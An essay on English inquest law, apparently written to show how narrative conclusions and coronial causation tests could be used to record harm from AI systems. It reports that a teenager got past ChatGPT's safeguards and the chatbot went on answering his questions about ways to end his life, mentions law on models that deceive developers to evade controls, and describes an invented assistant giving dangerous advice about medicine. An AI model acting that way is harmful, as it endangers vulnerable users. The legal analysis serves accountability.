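# The English inquest's narrative verdict as a model for recording what caused harm from an AI system

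## What an inquest decides, and why AI incidents raise the same problem

An inquest is a public hearing into a death in England and Wales. A coroner, an independent judicial officer, holds it to find out who died, and when, where and how. It ends with a formal finding, which lawyers called the verdict until the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 and now call the conclusion. Some conclusions are a word or two long, such as "accident" or "suicide". Others are a short factual account of how the person died, commonly called a narrative verdict. In either form, the law forbids wording that appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person.

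An inquest therefore puts causes on a public record and leaves liability to other courts. A similar procedure could be useful to anyone who has to record how an AI system harmed someone. But inquests cover only deaths, so the method applies only by analogy to harms such as a leaked file or a wrongly refused loan.

A coroner may not decide liability, but a bare account of the facts can greatly damage a person's reputation. Many people believe that an inquest may not criticise anyone, and official descriptions encourage this belief. *Coroners statistics 2025* (Ministry of Justice, 2026), for example, says that an inquest "does not seek to blame anyone". The Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, a chapter of guidance from the judge who leads the coroner service, includes a specimen entry for a hit-and-run. An unknown driver came down an ill-lit narrow street at high speed, knocked into parked cars,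 struck a man walking at the roadside and left without stopping. The formal conclusion for this account is "accident" or "road traffic collision".

The belief also misleads families, who often hear "accident" as a finding that nobody was to blame. The Chief Coroner calls this "a significant misunderstanding", since the word is neutral about liability and has no bearing on a later claim. According to the July 2025 text of the Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, "natural causes" is not in any way a finding that there was no fault either.

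### The coroner and the interested persons

Bindmans' *Relevant Aspects of Coronial Law*, a summary written for a court case, traces the office of coroner to 1194. Coroners used to be doctors or lawyers, but those who have taken office since 2013 must have at least five years' experience as a qualified lawyer. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, coroners must investigate a death if they have reason to suspect that it was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in state detention. According to the Ministry of Justice, coroners received reports of 147,814 deaths and opened 35,989 inquests in 2025. Inquests took 31 weeks on average.

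Coroners nearly always sit without a jury. Juries of seven to eleven people heard 527 inquests in 2025, about 1 per cent of the total. The law requires a jury for certain deaths, including violent or unnatural deaths in custody and deaths that result from a police officer's act or omission on duty.

An inquest has no parties. The Lord Chancellor (2023) writes in guidance on legal aid, "There are no defendants, only interested persons." Interested persons include close family and anyone who may, by an act or omission, have caused or contributed to the death. The Chief Coroner's *Interested Persons* stresses that the act need not be culpable and that it need only possibly have contributed. Interested persons receive the documents, question witnesses and make legal submissions about which conclusions are open to the coroner, but they may not argue about the facts.

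This arrangement suits an AI incident rather well, because the developer (which trained the model) and the deployer (which put it to use in a product or service) could both take part without anyone accusing them of anything. The model could not take part, because the statute refers to a "person" and English law does not treat software as one.

### Four questions and a five-part form

Under section 5 of the Act, the coroner must investigate four questions: who the deceased was, and how, when and where they came by their death. The coroner also collects the particulars needed to register the death. Neither the coroner nor the jury may express an opinion on anything else, except in reports about preventing future deaths. Most of the legal argument about inquests concerns the word "how".

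The answers go on the Record of Inquest, a form that the public can normally inspect. It has five parts:

1. The name of the deceased, if known.
2. The medical cause of death. The coroner or jury decides this and may depart from what the doctors put forward.
3. How, when and where the person came by their death. For a plumber who died of an asbestos disease, the Chief Coroner suggests "by exposure to asbestos fibres during the course of his occupation as a plumber".
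4. The conclusion. For the plumber it is "industrial disease".
5. The registration particulars, such as occupation and usual address.

Coroners reach the conclusion in Part 4 of the form in three stages. They first make findings of fact from the evidence. A coroner sitting alone announces these in court at whatever length the case needs, but many of them are not recorded on the form. Coroners then distil the findings into the answer to "how" for Part 3. Finally, they reach the conclusion for Part 4, which must follow from both the findings and that answer. They settle every fact on the balance of probabilities, and they treat an act as a cause if it probably contributed to the death in more than a minimal way.

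A short-form conclusion is a standard word or phrase. The rules list nine, including accident or misadventure, natural causes, suicide, industrial disease and road traffic collision. Coroners may use others, but the Chief Coroner prefers the listed ones because they are simple and easy to count.

A narrative conclusion is a brief factual statement of how the person came by their death. Coroners write one when a short-form conclusion of a word or two would leave out facts that the public interest requires. The Chief Coroner gives the example of a death in prison where the important issue is how two people came to share a cell. A narrative should be a few sentences, or one or two short paragraphs, and the higher courts have repeatedly told coroners to keep to that length. It can also contain a short-form conclusion, and the guidance calls a sharp division between the two "somewhat artificial".

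Narratives are common, although the Ministry of Justice does not count them separately in its statistics. Coroners and juries recorded 39,118 conclusions in 2025, and the ministry put 11,686 of them, or 30 per cent, in an "unclassified" group. That group includes narratives, conclusions that combine several short forms, and a few rare categories, so narratives made up at most 30 per cent of all conclusions.

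### Two readings of "how"

In an ordinary inquest, "how" means "by what means". Lawyers call this a Jamieson inquest, after the Court of Appeal case that settled that meaning in the 1990s. The account in Part 3 or Part 4 must be neutral and express no judgment. This restricts the record more than the investigation. According to the Chief Coroner's *The Article 2 inquest*, a coroner in a Jamieson inquest may look at the broader circumstances of a death but does not have to.

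The other reading came from a prison suicide, in *Regina (Middleton) v West Somerset Coroner and another* (2004). A prisoner had threatened to kill himself and then did. The inquest jury wrote a note about the Prison Service's failure in its duty to him, but the coroner refused to attach it to the formal record. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that "how" has a wider meaning when an inquest has to discharge the state's duty to investigate under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The jury must then give its factual conclusions on "by what means and in what circumstances" the person died. Section 5(2) of the Act now contains this wider meaning.

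The findings of a Middleton inquest may be judgmental. The Law Lords gave the example that the prisoner took his own life partly because the risk was not recognised and appropriate precautions were not taken. The limit on deciding liability still applies, so a coroner may not find that the state breached Article 2, because that would appear to decide a civil claim.

A death involving a private AI company would normally get a Jamieson inquest, because Article 2 places its duties on the state. A wider inquest requires an arguable breach of one of those duties. The state must have adequate legal regimes and administrative systems for protecting life, and it must take practical steps to protect a particular person when it is on notice of a clear and pressing risk to their life. The threshold is low, and the Chief Coroner tells coroners to look for no more than a "credible suggestion" of a breach.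 But the breach must be of the state's own duties, and courts do not readily find an arguable breach in a failure of care.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Maguire) v His Majesty's Senior Coroner for Blackpool & Fylde* (2023) shows that a death can involve both a deprivation of liberty and lapses in care without qualifying for the wider conclusion. Jackie Maguire, who had Down's syndrome, lived in a care home under a legal authorisation that deprived her of her liberty. She fell ill and refused to go to hospital. An out-of-hours doctor advised the ambulance crew that her condition was not serious enough to justify forcing her to go, and she died the next day of pneumonia and a perforated ulcer. Her mother argued that the jury should have given the wider conclusion, but all five justices disagreed. They held that the home's systems were capable of delivering proper care, and that individual lapses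 in operating them did not breach the state's duty to have such systems. They also held that none of the healthcare professionals had been on notice that her life was in danger.

The court was not considering software, so we can only infer how its decision applies to an AI company, but the inference looks fairly safe. A home looking after a detained woman on the state's behalf did not trigger the wider inquest, so one bad answer from a retailer's chat assistant is unlikely to. That could change if a prison or police force were running the model, or if the evidence suggested that the state had no working system for regulating such products. A coroner can also revisit the inquest's scope as evidence comes in. Unless the wider inquest is required, whoever writes up the AI system's part in the death has to use neutral words.

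### An invented case: the pharmacy assistant

In this invented case, a pharmacy chain (the deployer) offers its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about their medicines. The assistant runs on a language model that another company (the developer) trained and licensed to the chain. The chain has written a page of instructions telling the model to give clear and friendly answers, but the page doesn't cover medicines that a doctor has stopped. A pharmacist normally checks any reply about starting or stopping a medicine before it reaches a patient.

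One weekend the chain has that check switched off. On the Saturday, a patient asks the assistant whether she can restart her blood-thinning tablets. Her doctor stopped them the month before, after a stomach bleed. She writes that the doctor stopped them, that she feels well now and that she still has a box at home, but she doesn't mention the bleed. The assistant tells her to restart at her usual dose. She does, and on the Monday she dies of a second bleed.

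The coroner could easily complete most of the Record of Inquest, including her name, the medical cause of death, the date and place, and the registration particulars. "Accident" might well be a correct entry for Part 4. If Part 3 stated only that she bled to death after taking a blood thinner, the form would be accurate, but readers would not learn that a chat assistant was involved. To be useful, the account has to include the assistant's reply and the missing check.

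Almost every ordinary way of doing that accuses someone. "The chain disabled a safeguard" sounds like the start of a claim against the chain, and "the developer released a model that gives dangerous advice" like a claim against the developer. "She ignored her doctor" blames the dead woman. Making the model the subject does not help much. "The AI wrongly decided that she could restart" treats a program as a culprit and also excuses the two companies, since a reader who pictures the software making up its own mind is less likely to ask who supplied it and who removed the check. Yet all four contributed. If any one of the developer's model, the chain's weekend setting, the patient's question as she worded it, or the reply had been absent, she would probably not have taken the tablets.

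Three of those contributions are things that people did, which coroners have long practice in describing. The reply is different because of how developers make language models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next fragment. To train the model, the developer first runs it on enormous quantities of existing writing and adjusts the weights to make each prediction a little better. The developer then has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Training produces a learned policy, which is a set of tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs that nobody wrote down as rules.

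In an older pharmacy program, an engineer could find the line of code that printed the advice, and probably the name of whoever wrote it. Instead of such a line, the model has a tendency, spread across billions of weights, to answer some messages by saying that patients may restart a medicine their doctor has stopped. It might not give that reply to the same message in slightly different words. Most chat products also pick among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same question on the Sunday might have brought a different answer. People at the developer chose the training text and the scoring, and people at the chain chose the model and wrote its instructions, but none of them chose the reply that Part 3 has to explain.

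## The causal test and how far back it reaches

To fill in Part 3 for the pharmacy death, a coroner would have to pick a few causes from a long history that includes the patient's illness, her doctor's advice, the chain's weekend setting and the model's training. Coroners do this in the second of three stages, after finding the facts and before choosing a conclusion.

The findings of fact might include the time of the patient's message, the text of the reply, the number of tablets missing from the box and when someone at the chain switched off the pharmacist's check. If witnesses disagree, the Chief Coroner expects the coroner to give reasons for accepting one account over another. The coroner then leaves out most of the facts, and might record only the reply, the tablets and the bleed in Part 3. The order of the stages stops a coroner from starting with "accident" and working back to facts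 that suit it.

A jury goes through the same stages, but the coroner first decides which findings it may consider. The coroner asks whether a properly directed jury could make the finding on the evidence, and whether it would be safe to do so. Lawyers call this the "Galbraith plus" test, after the criminal case that supplied the first question. The second question matters most in disputes about causes, because experts often agree that something could have made a difference but cannot say that it did.

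### How sure, and how much

The usual statement of the causal test comes from a case about a prisoner's cancer. In January 2013 James O'Neill, aged 46, told a prison nurse that he was coughing up blood. She should have referred him to a doctor, and the NHS trust later accepted that a referral would have led to a diagnosis by about mid-February. Doctors found the cancer in July, when it had spread to his liver and right lung, and he died in October. His mother went to court because the coroner had not let the jury consider whether the delay shortened his life.

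In *Tainton v Preston and West Lancashire Coroner*, Leveson and Kerr (2016) separated two easily confused thresholds, which are how sure the coroner must be and how much the event must have contributed to the death. The coroner must find it more likely than not (over 50 per cent) that the event contributed "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially".

Suppose the pharmacy patient had also taken an ordinary painkiller that can irritate the stomach. A pathologist is 60 per cent sure that it made the bleed somewhat worse, although the blood thinner did most of the damage. The painkiller passes the test, because 60 per cent is sure enough and the contribution can be small. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the box held tablets of ten times the labelled strength, which would explain the whole death. The mislabelled tablets fail, because they probably weren't there, and the size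 of their possible contribution doesn't make up for that doubt. Someone deciding what to fix first would probably worry more about the tablets, and rightly, but the coroner at this stage is deciding what happened to one person.

Leveson and Kerr held that an event must have made "an actual and material contribution" to the death, so merely making it more probable is not enough either. An invented example shows why this excludes so much. Suppose 10 in 100 patients with an illness die if doctors treat them promptly, and 15 in 100 die if treatment comes late. Late treatment raises the risk by half. But if it never saves anyone who would have died with prompt treatment, about 10 of those 15 would have died anyway. A coroner who knew nothing else about one of the 15 would find only a one-in-three chance that the delay made the difference. The risk would have to more than double for that chance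 to pass 50 per cent.

O'Neill's mother lost on this point because her case depended on several unknowns. An oncologist told the inquest that chemotherapy can add two or three months of life, and at one stage agreed that O'Neill would probably have lived three months longer with it. Her answer assumed that the cancer had not spread too far by February, that he would have accepted chemotherapy and that he would have withstood its side effects. If each assumption were independently 70 per cent likely, the chance that all three held would be about 34 per cent. The judges made no such calculation, but they agreed with the coroner that there were too many unknowns for a jury to find safely that the delay had hastened his death.

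Harm from a chat assistant usually depends on a similar chain. The system produces text, a person reads it and acts differently, and the act does damage. Even if an investigator finds each link likely, the whole chain may not be likely.

### Figures about groups

Developers can often measure how frequently a model gives a certain kind of answer, so statistics tend to be available after an AI incident. Coroners may use statistics, but two High Court cases limit how much this evidence can prove.

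Carl Bibby died of a cardiac arrest after an ambulance came late. On the evidence, the ambulance service should have treated a second call as more urgent, and the crew would then have arrived 36 minutes sooner. An expert said that 80 per cent of severely unwell patients survive with prompt treatment and that Bibby probably would have too. The coroner did not let the jury decide whether the delay caused his death, partly because pathologists could not establish a medical cause. UK Human Rights Blog's *Coronial Causation* (2019) reports that the court held the jury should have decided, because the expert had considered Bibby's own circumstances as well as the general survival rate. The judges repeated an older remark that "being a figure in a statistic does not of itself prove causation", so the rate alone would probably not have been enough, even at 80 per cent.

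In the other case, a Mrs Johns died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos very often causes. Her council flat had contained asbestos boards until contractors removed them in 2003, over four days when she was living elsewhere. The coroner recorded that she died from exposure to asbestos in the flat. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Correlation does not imply causation* describes how the High Court struck out that finding. Nobody had shown that she breathed in loose fibres there, the disease has other causes, and she might have been exposed to asbestos elsewhere. The court accepted that the statistical link between asbestos and the disease was extremely strong, but it required some evidence specific to her.

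The same would go for a model. If tests showed that it gave dangerous advice in 60 per cent of conversations about stopped medicines, that would not establish what it told one patient in an unsaved conversation. In the pharmacy case, the log shows what the assistant replied, but the coroner would still need some sign that this patient acted on it. A few tablets missing from her box would be stronger evidence than a survey in which most customers said they follow the assistant's advice.

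In mesothelioma claims, civil courts can hold an employer liable for materially increasing the risk, even if no one can prove whose asbestos caused the harm. The High Court refused to apply that rule to inquests because judges had created it so that victims would not go without a remedy. A coroner may therefore have to leave out a cause for which a civil court would award damages. This helps keep the Record of Inquest separate from questions of liability, but it also means that a company missing from the Record may still be liable.

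### Omissions and possible causes

The lack of a pharmacist's check is an omission, and coroners apply the same two thresholds to omissions as to acts. Omissions are difficult to assess because coroners have to compare what happened with something that did not. For a finding of neglect, the Chief Coroner requires that adequate care would probably have saved or prolonged the person's life. A missed opportunity that might have made a difference is not enough. Neglect in an inquest also has a narrow meaning: a gross failure to provide basics such as food, warmth or obvious medical attention to someone who cannot get them unaided. A woman at home with a telephone is unlikely to meet that definition, but the coroner could still record that no pharmacist checked the reply, if a check would probably have helped.

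The Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), in guidance for coroners, warns against reducing "how" to whether the person would have died "but for" some act or omission. The coroner's idea of a cause is broader, so the painkiller in the earlier example contributed to the death even if the blood thinner alone would have killed her by the same evening. The broader idea makes less difference for omissions, because it is hard to see how a missing check contributed to anything unless the check would have changed something.

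In the wider, Middleton kind of inquest, the coroner may record an event as a possible cause if it is more than speculation but less than probable, though he does not have to. This power comes from *Lewis*, a 2009 case about a death in a young offender institution. The night officer who found the young man had no training in first aid or suicide prevention. He did not open the cell, and when he called for help he mentioned only breathing problems, so help came later than it should have. The coroner did not ask the jury about any of this. The Court of Appeal held that the coroner had no duty to do so, although he should have covered it in his prevention report. According to Law Gazette's *Coroners' courts*, the court also accepted that a potential cause could be just as relevant as an actual one where nobody is allocating blame.

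O'Neill's case added a duty to this power. Leveson and Kerr agreed that the jury could not safely call the late diagnosis a cause, but they held that the form was incomplete without it. Healthcare staff had admitted shortcomings when they gave evidence, so the coroner should have had the jury record these briefly and explain that no one could conclude that the shortcomings significantly shortened his life. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Possible causation and Art 2 conclusions* calls this an "interesting side-step" around *Lewis*. The ruling gave O'Neill's family a true account of his care without a causal finding that the evidence did not support.

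Ordinary inquests allow much less of this. The coroner records probable causes, and adds facts that did not cause the death only if the Record would be deficient without them. After the asbestos case, UK Inquest Law Blog argued that the Record could lawfully have mentioned the asbestos in the flat as a possible cause. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on *Lewis* and *Tainton*, which both concerned deaths in state custody.

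Since a death involving a private AI company would normally get an ordinary inquest, many of the facts engineers would most like recorded would stay off the form. People who write records of AI incidents don't have to copy this restriction. They could list possible causes under a separate heading and note what evidence is missing for each. The courts' reasoning supports this, because the case for leaving out a possible cause is weakest when the record decides nothing about fault.

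### How far back the coroner goes

No formula determines how far back a coroner should trace the causes of a death. In a 1994 case the Court of Appeal left it to the coroner to decide "at what point the chain of causation becomes too remote", and said this could be a very difficult question. The High Court quoted the passage in *Sharon O'Brien v HM Assistant Coroner for Sefton, Knowsley and St Helens*, which the Court of Appeal has since overturned on other grounds.

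In practice, coroners judge remoteness when they choose what to investigate and again when they choose what to record. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Scope of the inquest*, they must investigate anything that probably contributed to the death and may investigate anything that possibly did. They can leave out matters so remote that no one could argue they contributed. An investigation can therefore go further back than the Record.

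The O'Brien case shows how a coroner can limit an inquest too early. Linda O'Brien died in May 2020, and her family wanted the inquest to examine the police's earlier involvement in what lawyers describe as a domestic abuse case. The coroner limited it to the events immediately around her death, reasoning that "it simply cannot be known" whether an earlier arrest would have saved her. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) allowed the family's appeal, because his view of causation was wrong and all his other decisions rested on it. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal reopens scope of inquest in domestic abuse death*, he had applied too high a standard by asking for knowledge when the test is probability. Kirby (2026), in *The Court of Appeal rejects the premature restriction of scope*, concludes that coroners must not decide causation in advance on incomplete material. If the evidence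 could realistically lead to a causal finding, the inquest's scope has to allow for one.

This seems to conflict with O'Neill's case, in which "too many unknowns" was a good enough reason to withhold the question from the jury, but the cases differ mainly in when the coroner ruled. O'Neill's coroner ruled after hearing the oncologist for about an hour and a half, whereas Linda O'Brien's coroner ruled before the inquest had heard the evidence.

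An AI developer could argue at an early hearing that nobody can know why its model gave a particular answer. After the O'Brien appeal, that would be a poor reason for excluding the model's training from an inquest before anyone had looked at the developer's records. The same argument might still justify leaving a particular theory about the training off the form at the end. The inquest would exclude the makers of the model's chips from the start, because their work was necessary for the reply only in a trivial sense and doesn't explain how the patient came to restart her tablets.

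### Algorithms in the Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell was 14 when she died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. She had been doing well at school before she developed a depressive illness. The coroner, Andrew Walker, finished the inquest in September 2022, and The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022) printed his remarks in full. He found that the platforms she used had operated "using algorithms" in a way that, in some circumstances, resulted in "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not requested. He also found it likely that the harmful material she viewed had affected her mental health and had "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

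That finding addresses both *Tainton* thresholds, with "likely" for how sure he was and "more than minimal" for how much the material contributed. He did not find that Molly would have lived if she had never seen the material, and the test did not require him to. But the finding depends on a causal chain in which recommender systems, the software that selects posts for each user, supplied the material, the material affected Molly, and that effect contributed to what she did.

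*Molly's Inquest*, the Molly Rose Foundation's day-by-day account of the hearing, describes direct evidence that software had selected some of the material. In court, Pinterest executive Judson Hoffman saw the emails his company had sent Molly, including one that offered "10 depression pins you might like". A witness from Meta, which owns Instagram, answered questions about content ranking, which Instagram launched in 2016 to sort and personalise posts.

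The inquest also heard that in her last six months Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 (about 13 per cent, or 11 or 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. This is strong evidence that she saw a great deal of this material, but much weaker evidence about the algorithms, because the figure does not separate posts that Instagram recommended to her from those that she searched for or that came from accounts she followed.

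Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist, gave the coroner evidence on the material's effect. He thought it had likely placed Molly at risk, but that alone would not have been enough, because of the same problem O'Neill's family had faced. He also said that what she saw would "certainly affect her" and had made her feel more hopeless, which is evidence that the material actually affected her. Hoffman admitted that Pinterest had not been safe, while Meta's head of health and wellbeing defended the posts Molly had viewed. Their answers are more relevant to how the companies had behaved than to causation, since unsafe material does not harm everyone who sees it.

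No expert could measure the last step, from hopelessness to the act. The coroner inferred it from her illness, her age and the nature of the posts, some of which presented suicide as the inevitable end of a condition like hers. The inference seems fair under a test that requires only a probable and more than minimal contribution. He also recorded her depression as a cause alongside the material.

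Walker's finding about the algorithms is less certain than his finding about the material. He said that the binge periods were likely to have had a negative effect on Molly "if involving this content", which left open how much of the harmful material had come in them. His finding of a more than minimal contribution is about the material she viewed, however it reached her. His *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* separates the formal conclusion from the circumstances. The conclusion, a single sentence, attributes her death to an act of self-harm while she was suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". It mentions no algorithm or company, and the fact that software had chosen some of the posts appears only in the circumstances.

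Another inquest, in 2024, found no causal link between *The Jeremy Kyle Show*, a British television programme, and the death of a guest, according to a news report cited in *A review on causation in the Coroner’s Court* (Baskett and Asprey, 2024).

### ChatGPT in the Luca Cella Walker inquest

What the software had supplied was the hardest thing to establish in the Russell inquest, whereas a chatbot's output is usually easy to establish because the conversation is often still on the person's phone or account.

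Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died in May 2025. At the inquest in Winchester on 31 March 2026, a police officer gave evidence that Luca had asked ChatGPT about ways of ending his life a few hours before he died. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports the officer's account that the chatbot pointed Luca towards organisations such as Samaritans, but he got past this and it went on to answer his questions. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about why Luca was asking, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". Wilkinson was worried about the effect of AI software and felt unable to act because its scope was growing so fast.

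Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* gives the conclusion as suicide. The wording of the Record of Inquest is not publicly known. It is unclear whether Part 3 mentions ChatGPT or whether the coroner found that the exchange contributed to the death.

To record suicide, a coroner has to find that the person probably died from their own deliberate act and probably intended to die. Neither finding depends on what had influenced the person, so a conclusion of suicide does not show what part a chatbot played in the death, just as "accident" would be uninformative in the pharmacy case.

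A coroner who did apply the causal test would have to ask whether the exchange probably strengthened Luca's intention and whether the answers probably contributed to his acting on it. The press reports contain some evidence on both questions, but not enough to settle either. His questions suggest that he was already thinking of suicide when he opened the conversation, and the inquest heard that a bullying culture at his former school had been a "formative" factor in his mental health struggles. The chatbot could still have contributed, because a cause can contribute alongside older and larger ones, as the online material did in Molly Russell's case. But a transcript shows what the software produced, and the coroner would need other evidence, perhaps from a psychiatrist, about how the answers affected Luca.

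### Causal wording in AI incident laws

Laws that make companies report AI incidents also need causal wording, but they use it to decide when a company must tell the authorities. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a person's death. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident.

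In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with an example of what "indirectly" covers. An AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on the reading gives the patient the wrong treatment. A coroner could also accept that causal chain, but only if it was probable and the misreading contributed more than trivially to the harm. The Act sets no minimum contribution, and after a death a suspected causal link is enough. That threshold is sensible for a report that starts an investigation, but a final record that used it would present suspicions as findings.

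California's SB 53 covers much larger harms. Companies that develop the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model "causing death or bodily injury" and harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. "Materially contribute" is close to the coroner's phrase. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This last requirement applies even if nobody has been injured, whereas a raised risk alone is never enough for a coroner.

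The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". If another person had inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original wording made foreseeability and prevention part of the definition of a cause. Courts consider those questions when they decide who is liable, but a coroner can find a cause without answering them.

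The pharmacy death would probably not trigger a report under either American law, because only one person died and a wrong answer about tablets is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense. The European duty would apply only if the assistant counted as a high-risk system.

### The test applied to the pharmacy death

The coroner would start with the links between the reply and the bleed. The log preserves the reply, and the tablets missing from the box and traces of the drug in her blood would show that she took some. She might have decided to restart the tablets before she asked, but people seldom ask permission for something they are going to do anyway, and a relative might know what she had been planning. On these facts, the reply probably contributed to her taking the tablets.

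A pathologist would have to judge whether the tablets contributed to the bleed, and the answer could depend on the drug. Warfarin, an older blood thinner, takes several days to reach its full effect, so a dose or two over a weekend might have done very little. Several newer blood thinners work within hours. Her bleed the month before made the tablets more dangerous, but it also made her more likely to bleed without them.

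Suppose the coroner is 80 per cent sure that the reply led her to take the tablets and 70 per cent sure that the tablets made a real contribution to the bleed. If the two judgments are independent, the probability that both are right is 56 per cent, and the reply belongs in Part 3. With 70 and 65 per cent, it falls to about 46 per cent. Each judgment would still be probable on its own, so a coroner who considered them separately could record a cause that was more likely than not to be wrong.

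To decide whether switching off the check made a difference, the coroner would have to compare what happened with a weekend on which a pharmacist was reading the replies. Figures showing that pharmacists correct nine in ten dangerous replies would help, but after the Bibby case they would probably not be enough on their own. The coroner could show this patient's message to an experienced pharmacist and ask what they would have done. The patient had written that her doctor stopped the tablets, so most pharmacists would presumably have asked why before letting her restart. The coroner would also need to know how long customers usually waited for a checked reply, because a patient with a box of tablets in the cupboard might not have waited until Monday.

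Her own message also contributed, because it did not mention the earlier bleed. The coroner could record this only if mentioning the bleed would probably have changed the reply. Nobody can tell that from the log, so someone would have to send a preserved copy of the model the same message with the bleed included, more than once.

The inquest would probably go no further back than the model's training. The coroner could find that the model's tendency to give such replies probably came from its training, because nothing in the chain's instructions accounts for it. To record that a particular choice of training text or scoring by the developer contributed to the death, the coroner would need evidence that this choice probably produced the tendency. Without that evidence, the choice would be at most a possible cause, which a coroner in an ordinary inquest would normally leave off the form.

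## How a cause is worded without deciding liability

Once a coroner finds that the assistant's reply contributed to the pharmacy patient's death, the finding has to go on the Record of Inquest. Under section 10(2) of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, the record's answers to who died, and how, when and where, must not be worded so that they "appear to determine" civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

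The rule's condition about names applies only to criminal liability. A coroner may record an unlawful killing without naming the killer, but may not record negligence at all, even if the company's name is left out. In the prison suicide case that led to the wider kind of inquest, the Court of Appeal once held that a jury could find neglect in the prison's system as long as the finding named nobody. The Law Lords set that ruling aside in *R (Middleton) v West Somerset Coroner and another*.

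The rule exists because an inquest would be an unfair place to decide liability. Inquest juries once acted as grand juries and could charge a named person with murder, until Parliament removed that power. In *R (Glaister & Carr) v Assistant Coroner N Wales E&C*, the High Court judge Fordham (2025) pointed out that the rules of evidence are looser than at a criminal trial and that no advocate makes a closing speech for a person under suspicion. A pharmacy chain whose lawyers could not argue about the facts would have good reason to object to being called negligent in the Record.

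### What "appear to determine" rules out

Coroners can still be quite critical. The Chief Coroner says section 10(2) does not prohibit findings of fact "however robustly stated", because finding that someone failed to act in a particular way does not settle whether they are liable.

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard the law expects, and that this caused the damage. The statement "No pharmacist read the reply" is relevant to whether the chain met that standard. But a court could accept it as fact and still dismiss the claim, perhaps because the law did not require a pharmacist to check every message.

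A soldier died of hyperthermia (overheating) on duty in Iraq, and the coroner's narrative attributed his death to a serious failure to address his difficulty in adjusting to the climate. According to the summary in ICLR's *Regina (Smith) v Oxfordshire Assistant Deputy Coroner* (2008), one question for the High Court was whether those words broke the ban on deciding civil liability. The Chief Coroner's current guidance cites the case and gives "serious failure" as an example of what a coroner may write.

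Coroners should avoid the legal labels "negligence", "carelessness", "breach of duty" and "breach of Article 2", because section 10(2) rules out wording that would even "appear" to determine liability. Readers would take any of these labels for a ruling on a claim, whatever the coroner meant.

### Neutral and judgmental words

Which words are allowed also depends on the kind of inquest. In a Middleton inquest, which examines whether the state protected someone's life, the Chief Coroner allows "inadequate", "inappropriate", "insufficient", "lacking", "unsuitable" and "failure". An ordinary (Jamieson) inquest requires a neutral account, which should not include these words. Causal words such as "contributed to" are less of a problem, because even an ordinary inquest has to record what probably contributed to the death.

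The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No.17 Conclusions*, last revised in 2021, shows how to make a judgmental sentence neutral. In its example, a registrar, a hospital doctor below the rank of consultant, has treated a patient without asking for help. The judgmental version is that there was "a missed opportunity when the registrar failed to seek advice". The neutral version is that the registrar "did not seek advice" from a consultant he knew was nearby and available, and acted on his own.

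Changing "failed" to "did not" removes the suggestion that the registrar ought to have asked, but most readers will still conclude that from the facts the coroner then supplies. If anything, the neutral version is harder on him, because the judgmental one left open the possibility that he did not know the consultant was there. The Chief Coroner concedes that the difference in some cases may be "not much more than a matter of words". Still, the registrar can answer each of the neutral statements with evidence. He could show that the consultant was in theatre, whereas it is hard to know what evidence would disprove a "missed opportunity".

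### The model sentence from *Middleton*

The best-known judgmental wording is a sentence the Law Lords wrote about Colin Middleton, who hanged himself in Horfield prison in January 1999. Staff had opened a self-harm form on him the previous November and closed it a few days later. Three days before he died, he wrote to the wing governor about his mental illness. In a private note to the coroner, the jurors expressed concern that two officers with no prior knowledge of Middleton had closed the form, and said they believed his letter gave staff enough reason to open another. The Law Lords' sentence addresses much of what the note did but leaves out the jury's view that the Prison Service had failed in its duty.

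The wording begins with "The deceased took his own life", which nobody disputed. The next words, "in part because", introduce a cause and leave room for others, such as his illness, without dividing responsibility into shares.

The finding that "the risk of his doing so was not recognised" concerns what prison staff knew, but it also implies criticism, since staff can only fail to recognise a risk that was there. The last clause, "appropriate precautions were not taken to prevent him doing so", is more critical because "appropriate" implies that suitable precautions existed. But the Law Lords did not compare the prison's conduct with that of a reasonable prison service, or state that it had a duty to do more. A court hearing a negligence claim would have to consider both.

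The two clauses containing the criticism are in the passive, so the sentence mentions only the dead man. The Law Lords considered it a merit that the wording did not identify any individual. The passive causes little confusion in a prison case, because everyone knows who was holding Middleton. After an AI incident, the developer and the deployer may both have been able to recognise a risk, and readers of the same wording would not know which of them the coroner meant.

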